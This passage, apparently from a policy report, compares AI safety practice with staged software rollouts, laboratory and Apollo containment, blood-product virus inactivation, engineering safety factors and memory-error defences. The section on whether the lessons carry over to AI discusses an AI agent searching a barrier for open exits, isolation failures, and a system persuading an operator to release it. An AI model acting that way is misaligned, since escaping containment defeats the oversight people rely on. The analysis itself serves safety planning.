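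The benefit disappears if the company widens access too early. Suppose it does so after 30 days without a known problem. In the delayed case, about three events will have occurred by then, but almost none will have been noticed. Even if every event were visible immediately, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 days and a 50% chance of seeing none in the first week. When the company chooses the length of a stage, it is therefore guessing how rare the unidentified harm will be and how long it will take to become visible.

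### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the update went out at 04:09 UTC and that CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed more than eight million machines, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

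The update contained a detection rule that compared 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in tests and in several earlier updates to customers, the 21st field had held a wildcard that matches anything. Falcon had therefore never needed a value there, so months of trouble-free use had not tested the part that failed.

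CrowdStrike already released new versions of its Falcon software in stages. According to The Stack, they went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose which of their machines received them. Rapid updates to the detection rules skipped these steps. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code, and apparently nobody had expected data to crash a machine. An AI developer makes a similar judgement if it stages each new model but changes the model's standing instructions for all users at once.

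After the failure, CrowdStrike began canary testing (a trial on a small group) for rule updates too, followed by release to successively wider "rings" of machines. It collects data at each ring before moving to the next, and rolls the update back if problems appear. Customers can now choose when and where they receive these updates. The July fault crashed machines almost immediately, so even a short first stage would have caught it. If that stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed. Withdrawing the update quickly did much less to limit the damage, because machines that had already crashed did not recover when it was withdrawn. On 29 July, ten days after the failure, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online.

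### Restricted release of frontier models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages in 2026. It held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February. In April it offered the model, for cybersecurity use only, to partner organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts this first group at roughly 50 partners. In June the company added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

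Anthropic restricted the model's release mainly because of a hazard it had identified. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic said that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction.

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it previewed on 26 June, partly because it might have missed some hazards. The US government had asked for a limited release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives another reason for a phased release: benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

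OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* describes access by invitation only, with no waitlist and no access through ChatGPT. Approval applied to particular accounts, and permission to build software on the model did not cover using it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

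OpenAI expected the preview to last only weeks. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the US government's voluntary vetting framework, which allows up to 30 days before a public release. That is long enough to discover that a safeguard blocks legitimate work, but probably too short to discover that some users are slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot. Developers will also learn little about how a model treats a lonely teenager if its first users are security engineers scanning code. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, so limiting a release to such users reduces the number of uses but may increase the harm from each failure.

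Some commentators suspected that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview for publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the restriction with OpenAI's in 2019, when the company promoted GPT-2 while withholding it as too dangerous. The public later welcomed GPT-2's far stronger successors. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but the evidence of danger is much better this time. By June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

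According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the vetted organisations that use the November model must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 make a public version possible, which also increases the number of users. Restricting access to vetted organisations may stop working in practice if competitors release similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

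## Containing organisms and samples whose danger is unknown

Microbiologists keep a new virus behind a barrier while they find out what it does, and space agencies do the same with rock from another planet. They don't rely on staged access, which exposes a few people to the harm first, because even one release may be too many.

### Biosafety levels

American laboratories work at four biosafety levels (BSLs), each stricter than the one below. BSL-1 is for organisms that don't make healthy adults ill, and staff can work on an open bench. At BSL-2, staff use a ventilated cabinet for any work that might splash or create a mist. BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled, so the building also draws air from the corridors into the laboratory. BSL-4, according to Florida State University's *BSL-4*, is for dangerous agents that may spread through the air and have no available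 vaccine or therapy. Its staff work in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply.

Most of this equipment is general, since a filter or inward airflow works the same way on a known virus and an unknown one. Choosing the containment level for an organism that nobody has studied is difficult. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the standard American manual, is advisory and states that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

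The manual does offer defaults in its section *Agent Summary Statements*, which describes how a committee assigned biosafety levels to about 500 viruses, most of them carried by mosquitoes, ticks and similar animals. The committee put a virus at BSL-2 only if laboratories had enough experience with it to judge the risk. For some viruses it found that experience inadequate and recommended BSL-3, regardless of what was known about the severity of the disease. It also recommended handling close relatives of BSL-4 viruses at BSL-4 until laboratory data justified a lower level.

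These defaults require whoever wants less protection to justify it. The case of West Nile virus shows how a laboratory can do so. The manual now recommends BSL-2 because many laboratories work with the virus, researchers had published reports of only three laboratory infections in two decades (all from needles or other sharp objects), and the virus had already spread across the United States.

The defaults still depend on foresight, because someone has to recognise what a new virus is related to, and related viruses can differ in how dangerous they are. The manual places a whole group of insect viruses in a fairly low risk group by analogy with its few characterised members. Staff may also not know that a virus is present. *Biological Risk Assessment*, from the manual's previous edition, mentions a tumour cell line that carried a rodent virus without anyone knowing. Several laboratory workers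 caught the virus from mice that had received the cells.

A laboratory could avoid these judgements by handling everything at BSL-4, but the same text warns that unnecessary precautions add expense and burden, and that staff may then bypass them.

### Why the WHO moved to assessed risk

Laboratories previously tended to base the safety level on the organism's risk group alone, so that a group 3 organism meant a level 3 laboratory. In its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), the World Health Organization (WHO) instead asks them to assess the work as a whole, including the procedure, the quantity, the building and the skill of the staff. A sealed vial of blood containing Ebola virus, for example, poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood.

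WHO (2021) uses COVID-19 testing to show that the precautions a virus requires depend on what is done with it. People can do a rapid test outside a laboratory, but growing the virus in culture requires much stronger precautions. WHO also wanted laboratories with little money to spend it where it reduces risk most. An expensive ventilated building gives little protection if the electricity keeps failing, because the ventilation stops too.

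Basing precautions on a risk assessment is sensible for known organisms, but it provides less protection against unknown ones. An assessor needs the infectious dose, the route of transmission and the severity of the disease, and nobody knows these for a new organism. Where information is insufficient, WHO's manual advises laboratories to treat every specimen as potentially infectious and to ask for the patient's medical data, the suspected route of transmission and the place of origin.

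### How organisms have got out

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. People outside the laboratory fell ill in 56 of them, and 29 caused deaths. These counts cannot give a failure rate, because no one knows how many laboratories worked safely in those years or how many leaks went unreported.

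The laboratory infections with SARS, a severe respiratory disease, are informative because they came just after an epidemic that had killed nearly 800 people, when laboratories had every reason to be careful. In September 2003 laboratory tests confirmed that a 27-year-old researcher in Singapore had SARS, though he infected nobody else. WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) reports that he had been studying West Nile virus in a laboratory that also worked with the SARS virus, and that investigators found both viruses in one of the specimens. Any precautions he chose for West Nile virus were therefore aimed at the wrong hazard.

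In December 2003 a scientist in Taiwan caught the SARS virus in a BSL-4 laboratory. He was probably exposed on the 5th, flew to a conference in Singapore on the 7th, and began to feel unwell on the 10th, after flying home, according to UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS*. In the worst of these accidents, in Beijing in the spring of 2004, two graduate students at the National Institute of Virology became infected, and the outbreak reached nine people, one of whom died, according to Fleck. Chinese investigators later blamed a batch of virus that staff had taken to a laboratory with weaker containment, wrongly believing they had inactivated it.

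*The Scientific Response to a Pandemic* notes that these laboratories had the best equipment but lacked training and experience with pathogens. More broadly, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3% involved procedural errors by staff. Filters and airlocks do not stop a worker who has inhaled a virus from carrying it home.

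The drains at Pirbright, in southern England, are an example of a neglected exit. A government-backed research institute and a vaccine company on the site both worked with live foot-and-mouth virus, which causes a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. In August 2007 the disease appeared on a nearby farm, and over the next two months the number of infected premises rose to eight. Both organisations used the strain found in the outbreak. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the old, damaged drains before the waste water reached its final chemical treatment. Heavy rain may have helped spread it through the soil, and construction vehicles probably carried contaminated mud off the site.

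The foot-and-mouth virus escaped because the barrier was incomplete, not because anyone had failed to foresee what a familiar organism could do. Containment works against any organism while it is intact, but this fault might have released any other organism that could survive in the drains. In 1979, at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, staff removed a clogged exhaust filter, did not replace it and ran the machinery for several hours. Anthrax spores drifted over the surrounding area and killed 66 people, by the official count that Dhawan and colleagues repeat.

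### The Apollo quarantine

Space agencies face an extreme form of this problem because nobody has ever seen the organisms they want to contain. Planetary protection is the practice of preventing spacecraft from carrying life between worlds. Before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, scientists could not rule out lunar microbes. NASA therefore spent tens of millions of dollars on the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, where it isolated the astronauts and the rocks they brought back.

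The historian Dagomar Degroot examined NASA's records in a 2023 study in the journal *Isis*. As Deccan Herald recounts, scientists at a 1964 conference agreed that quarantine was necessary but would probably fail. They expected at most to slow any microbes down until someone found a countermeasure. NASA nevertheless told the public that it could protect the planet.

The Apollo quarantine was first breached before the astronauts reached the laboratory, when their capsule vented air during its descent. They then opened its hatch in the Pacific. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions, David Sencer, who chaired the committee overseeing the quarantine, had written to the head of NASA after seeing the results of a rehearsal. He warned that if organisms escaped during the recovery at sea, the rest of the quarantine would be useless. But NASA wanted the quarantine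 to interfere with the mission as little as possible, and changing the recovery would have interfered a good deal.

Inspectors found that the laboratory's glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves) and sterilisers cracked, leaked or flooded. In the weeks after the return, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to go into quarantine. The plans for a fire or a medical emergency also involved breaking the isolation. Degroot concludes that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed".

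The Apollo astronauts' good health was no evidence that their quarantine worked, because if the Moon has no life, they would have stayed healthy even if the quarantine was useless. Inspections and rehearsals did provide evidence of how well it worked, and their results were poor.

The length of the quarantine also rested on an assumption. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* says it was 21 days, which is enough only if an infection causes symptoms within three weeks. Even anthrax, an earthly disease that doctors had studied for a century, took 43 days to develop in some people at Sverdlovsk.

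### One in a million for samples from Mars

Mars is a likelier home for life than the Moon, and planners have tried to give its samples a numerical limit. A panel of the European Science Foundation proposed in 2012 that the probability of releasing even one unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or larger should be below one in a million. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.)

The attraction of this criterion is that it doesn't require anyone to estimate how dangerous Martian life is. The probability of harm is

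P(harm) = P(release) × P(the particle is alive, given release) × P(it does harm, given both)

Nobody can estimate the last two factors confidently, but neither can exceed 1. If P(release) is below one in a million, so is P(harm) from a release, whatever the organism is like. This is the kind of bound a safety case needs, with its assumptions stated, and the Apollo planners never had one.

One assumption is the size of the particle. Earlier plans had used 0.2 micrometres, roughly the size of the smallest free-living cell that biologists at a 1998 workshop thought possible. Biologists then found bacteria that slip through filters of about that size. They also paid more attention to gene transfer agents, virus-like particles about 0.03 micrometres across that carry genes from one bacterium to another. A Martian particle might therefore do harm without being a whole cell, so the panel cut the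 diameter by a factor of 20, to 0.01 micrometres. It said that no released particle should be larger than 0.05 micrometres, and wanted experts to keep reviewing the figures as biology advanced.

A container that met the old requirement might therefore have let through things that the newer requirement is meant to stop. People discovered this gap by learning more about organisms on Earth, without needing to identify a Martian organism.

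The other weakness is that the one-in-a-million requirement can't be checked by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a mission meets it would take about three million tests without a failure, so engineers have to calculate the probability from the barriers. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail together one time in a million. But if a hard landing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking all three at once, the true probability is about a hundred times higher than the requirement allows. Calling a sample "sterilised" also assumes that heat or radiation which destroys the large molecules of earthly life would do the same to life elsewhere, which seems fairly safe for anything built from carbon compounds.

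None of this has had a real test yet. NASA's Perseverance rover has filled about 30 sample tubes on Mars, which NASA and the European Space Agency planned to bring to Earth. In 2024 NASA said the return could cost $11 billion and happen as late as 2040, and in January 2026 Congress declined to fund the existing programme. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 and bring samples back about three years later. Gizmodo describes a proposal to build a containment laboratory on the Moon, so that any leak would happen far from Earth.

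### When a general measure did cover unknown viruses

Blood products offer much better evidence, because they exposed a general safeguard to hazards nobody had identified, and doctors could count the patients who fell ill. People with haemophilia A lack a clotting protein called factor VIII. From the late 1960s manufacturers extracted it from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. If one donor in 10,000 carries a virus, a pool of 20,000 donations has an 86% chance of containing it (1 − 0.9999^20,000).

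As a result, by the mid-1980s about half of the roughly 16,000 Americans with haemophilia had HIV. In studies of the time, nearly everyone who received untreated concentrate for the first time developed "non-A, non-B hepatitis", so named because doctors recognised the liver disease but had not found the virus.

Bernard Horowitz and colleagues at the New York Blood Center developed a treatment that American regulators first licensed for factor VIII in 1985. The manufacturer mixes the protein solution with an organic solvent and a detergent, holds it for several hours and then removes the chemicals. The solvent and detergent break up the envelope of fatty molecules that many viruses, including HIV and hepatitis B, need to enter a cell. Factor VIII has no envelope, so most of it survives.

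Scientists identified the main cause of non-A, non-B hepatitis, the hepatitis C virus, only in 1989, and blood banks had no test for it until 1990. For about five years the treatment protected patients against a virus that nobody could detect in a donor. Researchers had reason to expect this protection, because in 1983 they had shown that chloroform, which dissolves fats, stopped the unknown agent from infecting chimpanzees. That was good evidence that the virus had a fatty envelope.

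Since then doctors have given patients many millions of doses of properly treated products without a confirmed transmission of HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C. The absence of HIV transmission can't be credited to the treatment alone, because donor testing and heat treatment arrived at about the same time. The evidence on hepatitis C is clearer, and an accidental comparison in the 1990s added to it. One American brand of intravenous immunoglobulin, an antibody product made from plasma, still had no dedicated step to inactivate viruses, and in 1993 and 1994 it infected patients with hepatitis C. In one study, 23 of 210 recipients (11%) caught the virus, compared with none of 52 who had received other brands. The manufacturer then added solvent and detergent treatment.

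The new donor test may have contributed to that outbreak. It excluded donors with antibodies to hepatitis C, and so probably removed antibodies that had been neutralising the virus in the pool, a protection nobody had known about.

West Nile virus, which reached North America in 1999, was a later surprise. In 2002 at least 23 Americans caught it from transfusions of ordinary blood components. The virus has an envelope, and investigators linked no case to treated plasma products.

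Viruses without an envelope survived the treatment used on plasma products. Around 1990, treated factor VIII gave hepatitis A to about 50 people with haemophilia in Italy, and smaller clusters followed in other countries. Parvovirus B19, which can cause severe anaemia in vulnerable patients, also infected recipients of treated plasma. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, have neither an envelope nor genes. British pathologists found the abnormal protein in the spleen of a man with haemophilia who had received British plasma products and died of another cause.

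Manufacturers responded by adding safeguards that do not depend on a virus having an envelope. Heat damages many viruses with or without one, and filters with pores of 0.015 to 0.035 micrometres catch particles by size, though the smallest viruses may still pass through the coarser filters. Combining safeguards is useful because each one misses different viruses.

A treatment also has to reach everything in the batch. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories used formaldehyde to kill the virus in its polio vaccine. The vaccine passed the required safety tests, but some batches still contained live virus. Dhawan and colleagues report that it severely paralysed 164 people and killed 10. Polio vaccines of the period also carried SV40, a monkey virus that nobody knew was in the kidney cells used to make them, and millions of people received it. SV40 has no envelope, so solvent and detergent would probably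 not have inactivated it either.

### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Each of these measures works against a class of hazards, including members nobody has identified. Solvent and detergent destroy enveloped viruses, including undiscovered ones, and a filter stops particles above a certain size. A safety case can claim that a hazard-agnostic barrier covers unknown members of a class if it names the property that defines the class and gives evidence that the barrier works against hazards with that property. Saying only that a system is "contained" omits this information, which a reviewer needs to check. The claim does not extend to hazards that lack the property.

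One objection to applying any of this to AI is that a microbe doesn't look for a way out. Viruses mutate at random, and an enveloped virus can't easily do without its envelope. A capable AI agent can examine its surroundings, try one route after another and learn from each failure. Suppose a barrier has 10,000 possible exits and one of them is open. A microbe that drifts against five at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting out, while an agent that can test all 10,000 will find the open one.

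The objection is correct about failure rates. A record of few laboratory leaks, or of few escapes by earlier, weaker models, isn't enough to estimate how likely a system is to escape if it searches for a way out. Isolation failures at OpenAI in 2026 show that the concern is not just theoretical. It is also unsafe to multiply the failure rates of separate barriers to estimate the chance that all of them fail, because an agent that gets through the first can keep working on the second.

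Other lessons matter more when the contained agent can search for a way out. It may find an unlisted exit like the drains at Pirbright, so the people who build the barrier should look for exits first. Leaving out a connection is safer than guarding it, because searching can't find a route that doesn't exist. It still makes sense to start at a high containment level and move down on evidence, provided the evidence comes from attempts to break out and not merely from a quiet period. The lesson of the Apollo fire plans also still applies, that a barrier staff have to break in an emergency is only as good as the plan for that emergency. People remain an exit in both cases, since a laboratory worker can carry a virus home without knowing it and an AI system may persuade an operator to let it out.

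A laboratory can be useful without ever releasing its microbes, but an AI system is useful only if it releases its answers. It resembles blood plasma, which has to leave the factory and enter people. Solvent and detergent work on plasma because the dangerous viruses have a fatty envelope and the clotting protein doesn't. Nobody has found a comparable physical difference between harmful and helpful answers. Isolation can therefore limit what an AI system does directly to other computers, but it does much less to limit what people do with its answers.

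## Adding safety factors and margins

Whoever builds a barrier has to decide how strong to make it. Engineers usually calculate the load they expect and then build for more. The safety factor is the ratio between the two:

safety factor = largest load the structure can bear without a given type of failure / load it is expected to bear

Strictly speaking, a safety margin is a difference rather than a ratio. An example is the minimum distance between aircraft in flight. Hansson dates numerical safety factors to about the second half of the nineteenth century. In the 1860s the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

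### How large the factors are

Aircraft have small safety factors because extra weight increases fuel use on every flight. American and European rules require an airliner's structure to carry 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, the same factor as for spark-safe circuits. Pressure vessels can be heavier, and the most widely used part of the American code limits the stress in their steel to 1/3.5 of its tensile strength. Until the late 1990s the limit was a quarter. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives a factor of 4 or more for fasteners on critical structures, and notes that engineers who can't use a high factor may compensate with more frequent inspections and tighter control of manufacturing.

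Modern building codes split the safety factor into parts, one for each kind of uncertainty. *Reliability Requirements* explains that the designer multiplies the effect of each load by one partial factor and divides the strength of the material by another. European codes commonly use 1.35 for permanent loads, 1.5 for variable loads such as people and snow, and 1.5 for concrete. Suppose a concrete floor weighs 100 tonnes and has to carry 50 tonnes of people and furniture. The designer plans for 135 + 75 = 210 tonnes. If the strength of the concrete limits the floor, the floor needs a nominal strength of 210 × 1.5 = 315 tonnes, or 2.1 times the expected load of 150 tonnes.

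### What the reserve is for

Drawing on earlier work by Knoll and Moses, Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover:

1. loads higher than anyone foresaw
2. material worse than anyone foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
4. failure mechanisms that may be unknown
5. human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities. The other three entries concern mistakes or gaps in the engineers' knowledge, which are much harder to quantify.

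A safety factor can protect against an unknown mechanism because anything that weakens the structure, whether rust, a bad weld or an undiscovered kind of brittleness, uses up the same reserve of strength. With a safety factor of k, a structure under its expected load survives any loss of strength smaller than 1 − 1/k, which is a third for a factor of 1.5, half for 2 and 71% for 3.5.

Large mistakes can exceed any practical safety margin. When the European codes were being introduced, the engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argued that gross errors in design or construction endanger the public most, and that too much emphasis on partial safety factors obscures this. For example, a hotel walkway in Kansas City collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people, after a change to its hanging rods doubled the load on connections that were already too weak.

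### Why engineers keep factors beside probabilities

Engineers can instead calculate the probability of failure directly. Suppose a batch of beams has a mean strength of 2 units, with a standard deviation of 0.4 (20% of the mean), and each beam has to carry a load of 1 unit. The load is (2 − 1)/0.4 = 2.5 standard deviations below the mean strength, so if strength follows a normal distribution, about 0.6% of the beams are too weak.

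Strength might instead follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of strength is normally distributed. If the mean and spread of strength stay the same, its logarithm has a mean of 0.674 and a standard deviation of 0.198. The logarithm of the load is zero, which is 3.4 standard deviations below the mean, so only about 0.03% of the beams are too weak.

The estimated chance that a beam is weaker than the load is about 18 times as high under the normal distribution as under the lognormal, and a modest test programme won't show which is right. If engineers break 30 beams, the chance that none is weaker than the load is 83% under the normal distribution and 99% under the lognormal. The two distributions also look much the same in the middle. Hansson makes the same point with the gamma and lognormal distributions, which are even harder to tell apart.

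The two estimates differ more as the structure gets safer. If the mean strength is three times the load, with the same 20% spread, the normal distribution gives a failure chance of about 1 in 2,300 and the lognormal about 1 in 39 million. The example safety case at the start had a target of one in ten million. The beam would meet that target under the lognormal distribution, but under the normal distribution its failure chance would be more than 4,000 times too high.

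Reliability engineers, who calculate failure probabilities, rightly object that a safety factor by itself does not show the level of risk. Suppose beam strength is normally distributed and averages twice the load, giving a safety factor of 2. If the standard deviation is 10% of the average strength, about 1 beam in 3.5 million is too weak, but if it is 30%, about 1 in 21 is. Safety factors can also waste material. In *Structural design code of the 21th century*, researchers at TUM are looking for "hidden safety", the extra strength that comes from cautious simplifications in design codes.

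Modern codes partly meet the objection, because their writers choose partial factors to reach a required reliability. But *Reliability Requirements* notes that they do this for whole classes of structures, using generalised assumptions about uncertainty and consequences. If those assumptions include the wrong distribution, the factor will be wrong too. Experience corrects such errors slowly. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers rarely measure the actual stresses in a structure, and most structures never collapse, so nobody generally learns how much spare strength they had.

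Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but in most applications there is too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. Safety factors also remain indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. The abstract of *Reliability based structural design* similarly concedes that the probabilistic approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that in practice engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it.

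### Tacoma Narrows

A safety factor also depends on foresight. Engineers typically set it against a particular failure mechanism, as Hansson notes, so a part may need one factor against bending out of shape and another against fatigue. A large factor against one mechanism may give no protection against another.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November. Its designers had allowed for a steady sideways wind pressure of 50 pounds per square foot. The wind that destroyed it blew at about 42 miles per hour and exerted roughly 5 pounds per square foot, so by the designers' measure the bridge had a safety factor of about ten.

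But the deck was narrow, shallow and very flexible, and it began to twist. The twisting changed the airflow, which then pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. Each swing took in more energy from the wind than friction in the structure could remove. A stronger deck of the same shape might have lasted longer, but it would still have twisted. Preventing that required a stiffer deck or a different shape. The replacement, which opened in 1950, had a wider deck and deep open trusses, and engineers had tested models of it in a wind tunnel.

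Wind had already wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and witnesses had described their decks heaving and twisting. Yet by the 1930s most bridge designers treated wind as a steady push. The reserve of ten was real but measured against the wrong quantity, like the shock limit on a button battery.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

AI developers have tried to leave a similar margin below the capabilities they consider dangerous. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, from September 2023, tried to quantify this margin using "effective compute", roughly the computation that training a model would have taken without improvements in technique. Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of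 concern.

If that level is 60 units, a sixfold buffer means the tests trigger at 10. A model at 9.9 units passes, and training continues. By the next test it may have reached 39.6 units. It then fails, but in the worst case the remaining buffer is only a factor of about 1.5.

Even this depended on Anthropic knowing where 60 was. Engineers can find the strength of a beam by breaking some beams, but Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that nobody had yet built a model at the next danger level.

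Improvements after training, such as better prompts or tools, also reduce the reserve. An improvement equivalent to doubling training compute would use up a reserve of 1.5. Anthropic's policy partly allowed for this with tests every three months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators who set limits on training compute could add a roughly tenfold buffer for such improvements, which it considers unlikely to let a model skip several generations. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that a single technique often helps with only a narrow range of tasks. The same buffer may therefore be ample for one ability and too small for another.

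Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. The October 2024 policy instead required an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold. It kept the fourfold increase as one trigger for a full assessment. The other trigger was six months of accumulated improvements after training, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. The version in force since July 2026 has no numerical buffer.

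Dropping the number was honest, since nobody could defend choosing 6 over 4 or 10. But a reviewer could check whether a model was within a factor of 6, whereas they have to judge an argument to decide whether it is "sufficiently far".

### Margins in current rules

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below each critical capability level, so that a model should not reach that level between assessments without first triggering an alert. Google may move the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. It may also move a threshold after an alert if the model is far from the critical level and the risk is still acceptable. Adjusting the buffer to the rate of progress makes sense, because a 1.5-fold margin in effective compute lasts only about two months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The framework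 does not specify the buffer's size or unit.

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the margin is closer to a rule about the burden of proof. OpenAI commits to including "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. It gives the example of having treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This avoids having to measure how far a model is from a threshold, but it works only for thresholds that OpenAI has already defined.

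The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk and to apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk (such as a model that improves after assessment), errors in the assessment (such as testers failing to bring out an ability), and people getting around safeguards. Signatories must also report the margin to the EU's AI Office, along with foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risk would fail.

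The Code's margin requirement is better specified than a promise of caution, although it sets no minimum size. Developers must consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which suggests a way to choose the size. A company could compare its estimates before release with the best results anyone later obtained from the same models. But the Code applies the margin to each "identified systemic risk", and the uncertainties it lists do not include unknown routes to harm. Google's critical levels have the same limit because the company derives them from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm.

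*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) nevertheless counts safety margins as a sign that a framework can cope with risks its developer did not foresee. This is partly right, because a developer that adds protections early may happen to block an unlisted misuse that needs the same abilities as a listed one. But a model far below the threshold for weapons may still have no margin against flattering its users, just as the bridge had none against twisting.

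### A reserve needs a unit

Dividing one load by another makes sense because zero means no load and every extra tonne is the same size. Scores on AI tests usually lack both properties. If a model scores 40% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and its developer considers 80% dangerous, dividing the scores gives a safety factor of 2. But guessing alone would score 25%, and measuring from there gives a factor of 55/15, or about 3.7. On a harder test, the same model might score 5% against a danger level of 50%, for a factor of 10.

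Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is a general obstacle, because the powerful mathematical tools of reliability engineering need quantities whose scale has known properties, and AI evaluation has few of those. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a threshold halfway to human expert level, where "halfway" has meaning only on an agreed scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) raises the objection that difficulty may work so differently for people and for AI that any common scale is wishful thinking. It also notes that people had to invent temperature as a measurable quantity, so the lack of a unit today doesn't prove there can never be one.

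Developers have two substitutes. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin in which a model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous tasks, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* makes a similar proposal. Such a model has some margin, even if nobody can express it as a ratio. The other substitute is a margin in the testers' effort, for example working harder to bring out an ability than any attacker would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers working that hard probably too conservative to be worth the effort. It leaves open how much effort is enough, because testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance.

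Safety factors work better on quantities that already have units, such as money, days and numbers of users. The agent limited to $5,000 of payments in any 24 hours could lose at most $30,000 through them in the 5.1 days before the company stopped it. If the company can bear a loss of $60,000, it has a safety factor of 2. The company could take up to 12 days to stop the agent, more than twice as long as planned, without losing more than that through payments.

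## Hardening software against vulnerabilities nobody has found

Unlike the wind on a bridge, people who attack software look for its weakest part. For nearly thirty years, software makers have been adding defences against flaws they haven't found, and attackers have been getting round those defences. No other field has tested general safeguards against opponents for so long. Most of the record concerns one kind of flaw, the memory error.

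### How a memory error gives an attacker control

In C and C++, the older languages behind most operating systems and browsers, nothing automatically stops a program from writing past the end of the memory it has reserved. If a program reserves 100 bytes for a name and someone sends 150, the last 50 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, an error called a buffer overflow. The overwritten data may include a return address, which tells the program where to continue after the current function, so an attacker who chooses those bytes can choose what the program does next. In another common error, use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has given up, which may already hold an attacker's data.

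Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the flaws it fixed each year were memory errors, and Google later gave the same share for serious flaws in its Chrome browser. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, counted 58 flaws that attackers were caught using in 2021 before a fix existed. Of these, 39 (67%) were memory errors.

A developer has to find a memory error to fix it. But attacks that exploit these errors tend to share a few steps, such as overwriting an address or running code the attacker has sent. A defence can block one of those steps whichever error the attacker used.

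### What each defence blocks

A stack canary is a secret number placed in front of a return address. A buffer overflow that reaches the address also changes the number, so the program checks the number before returning and stops if it has changed. Nyman (2019), in *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries*, notes that all major operating systems use canaries, but that attackers can defeat them by reading the secret from memory or guessing it. *CleanStack* (2025) adds that existing stack defences miss attacks that change a function's variables without changing the return address.

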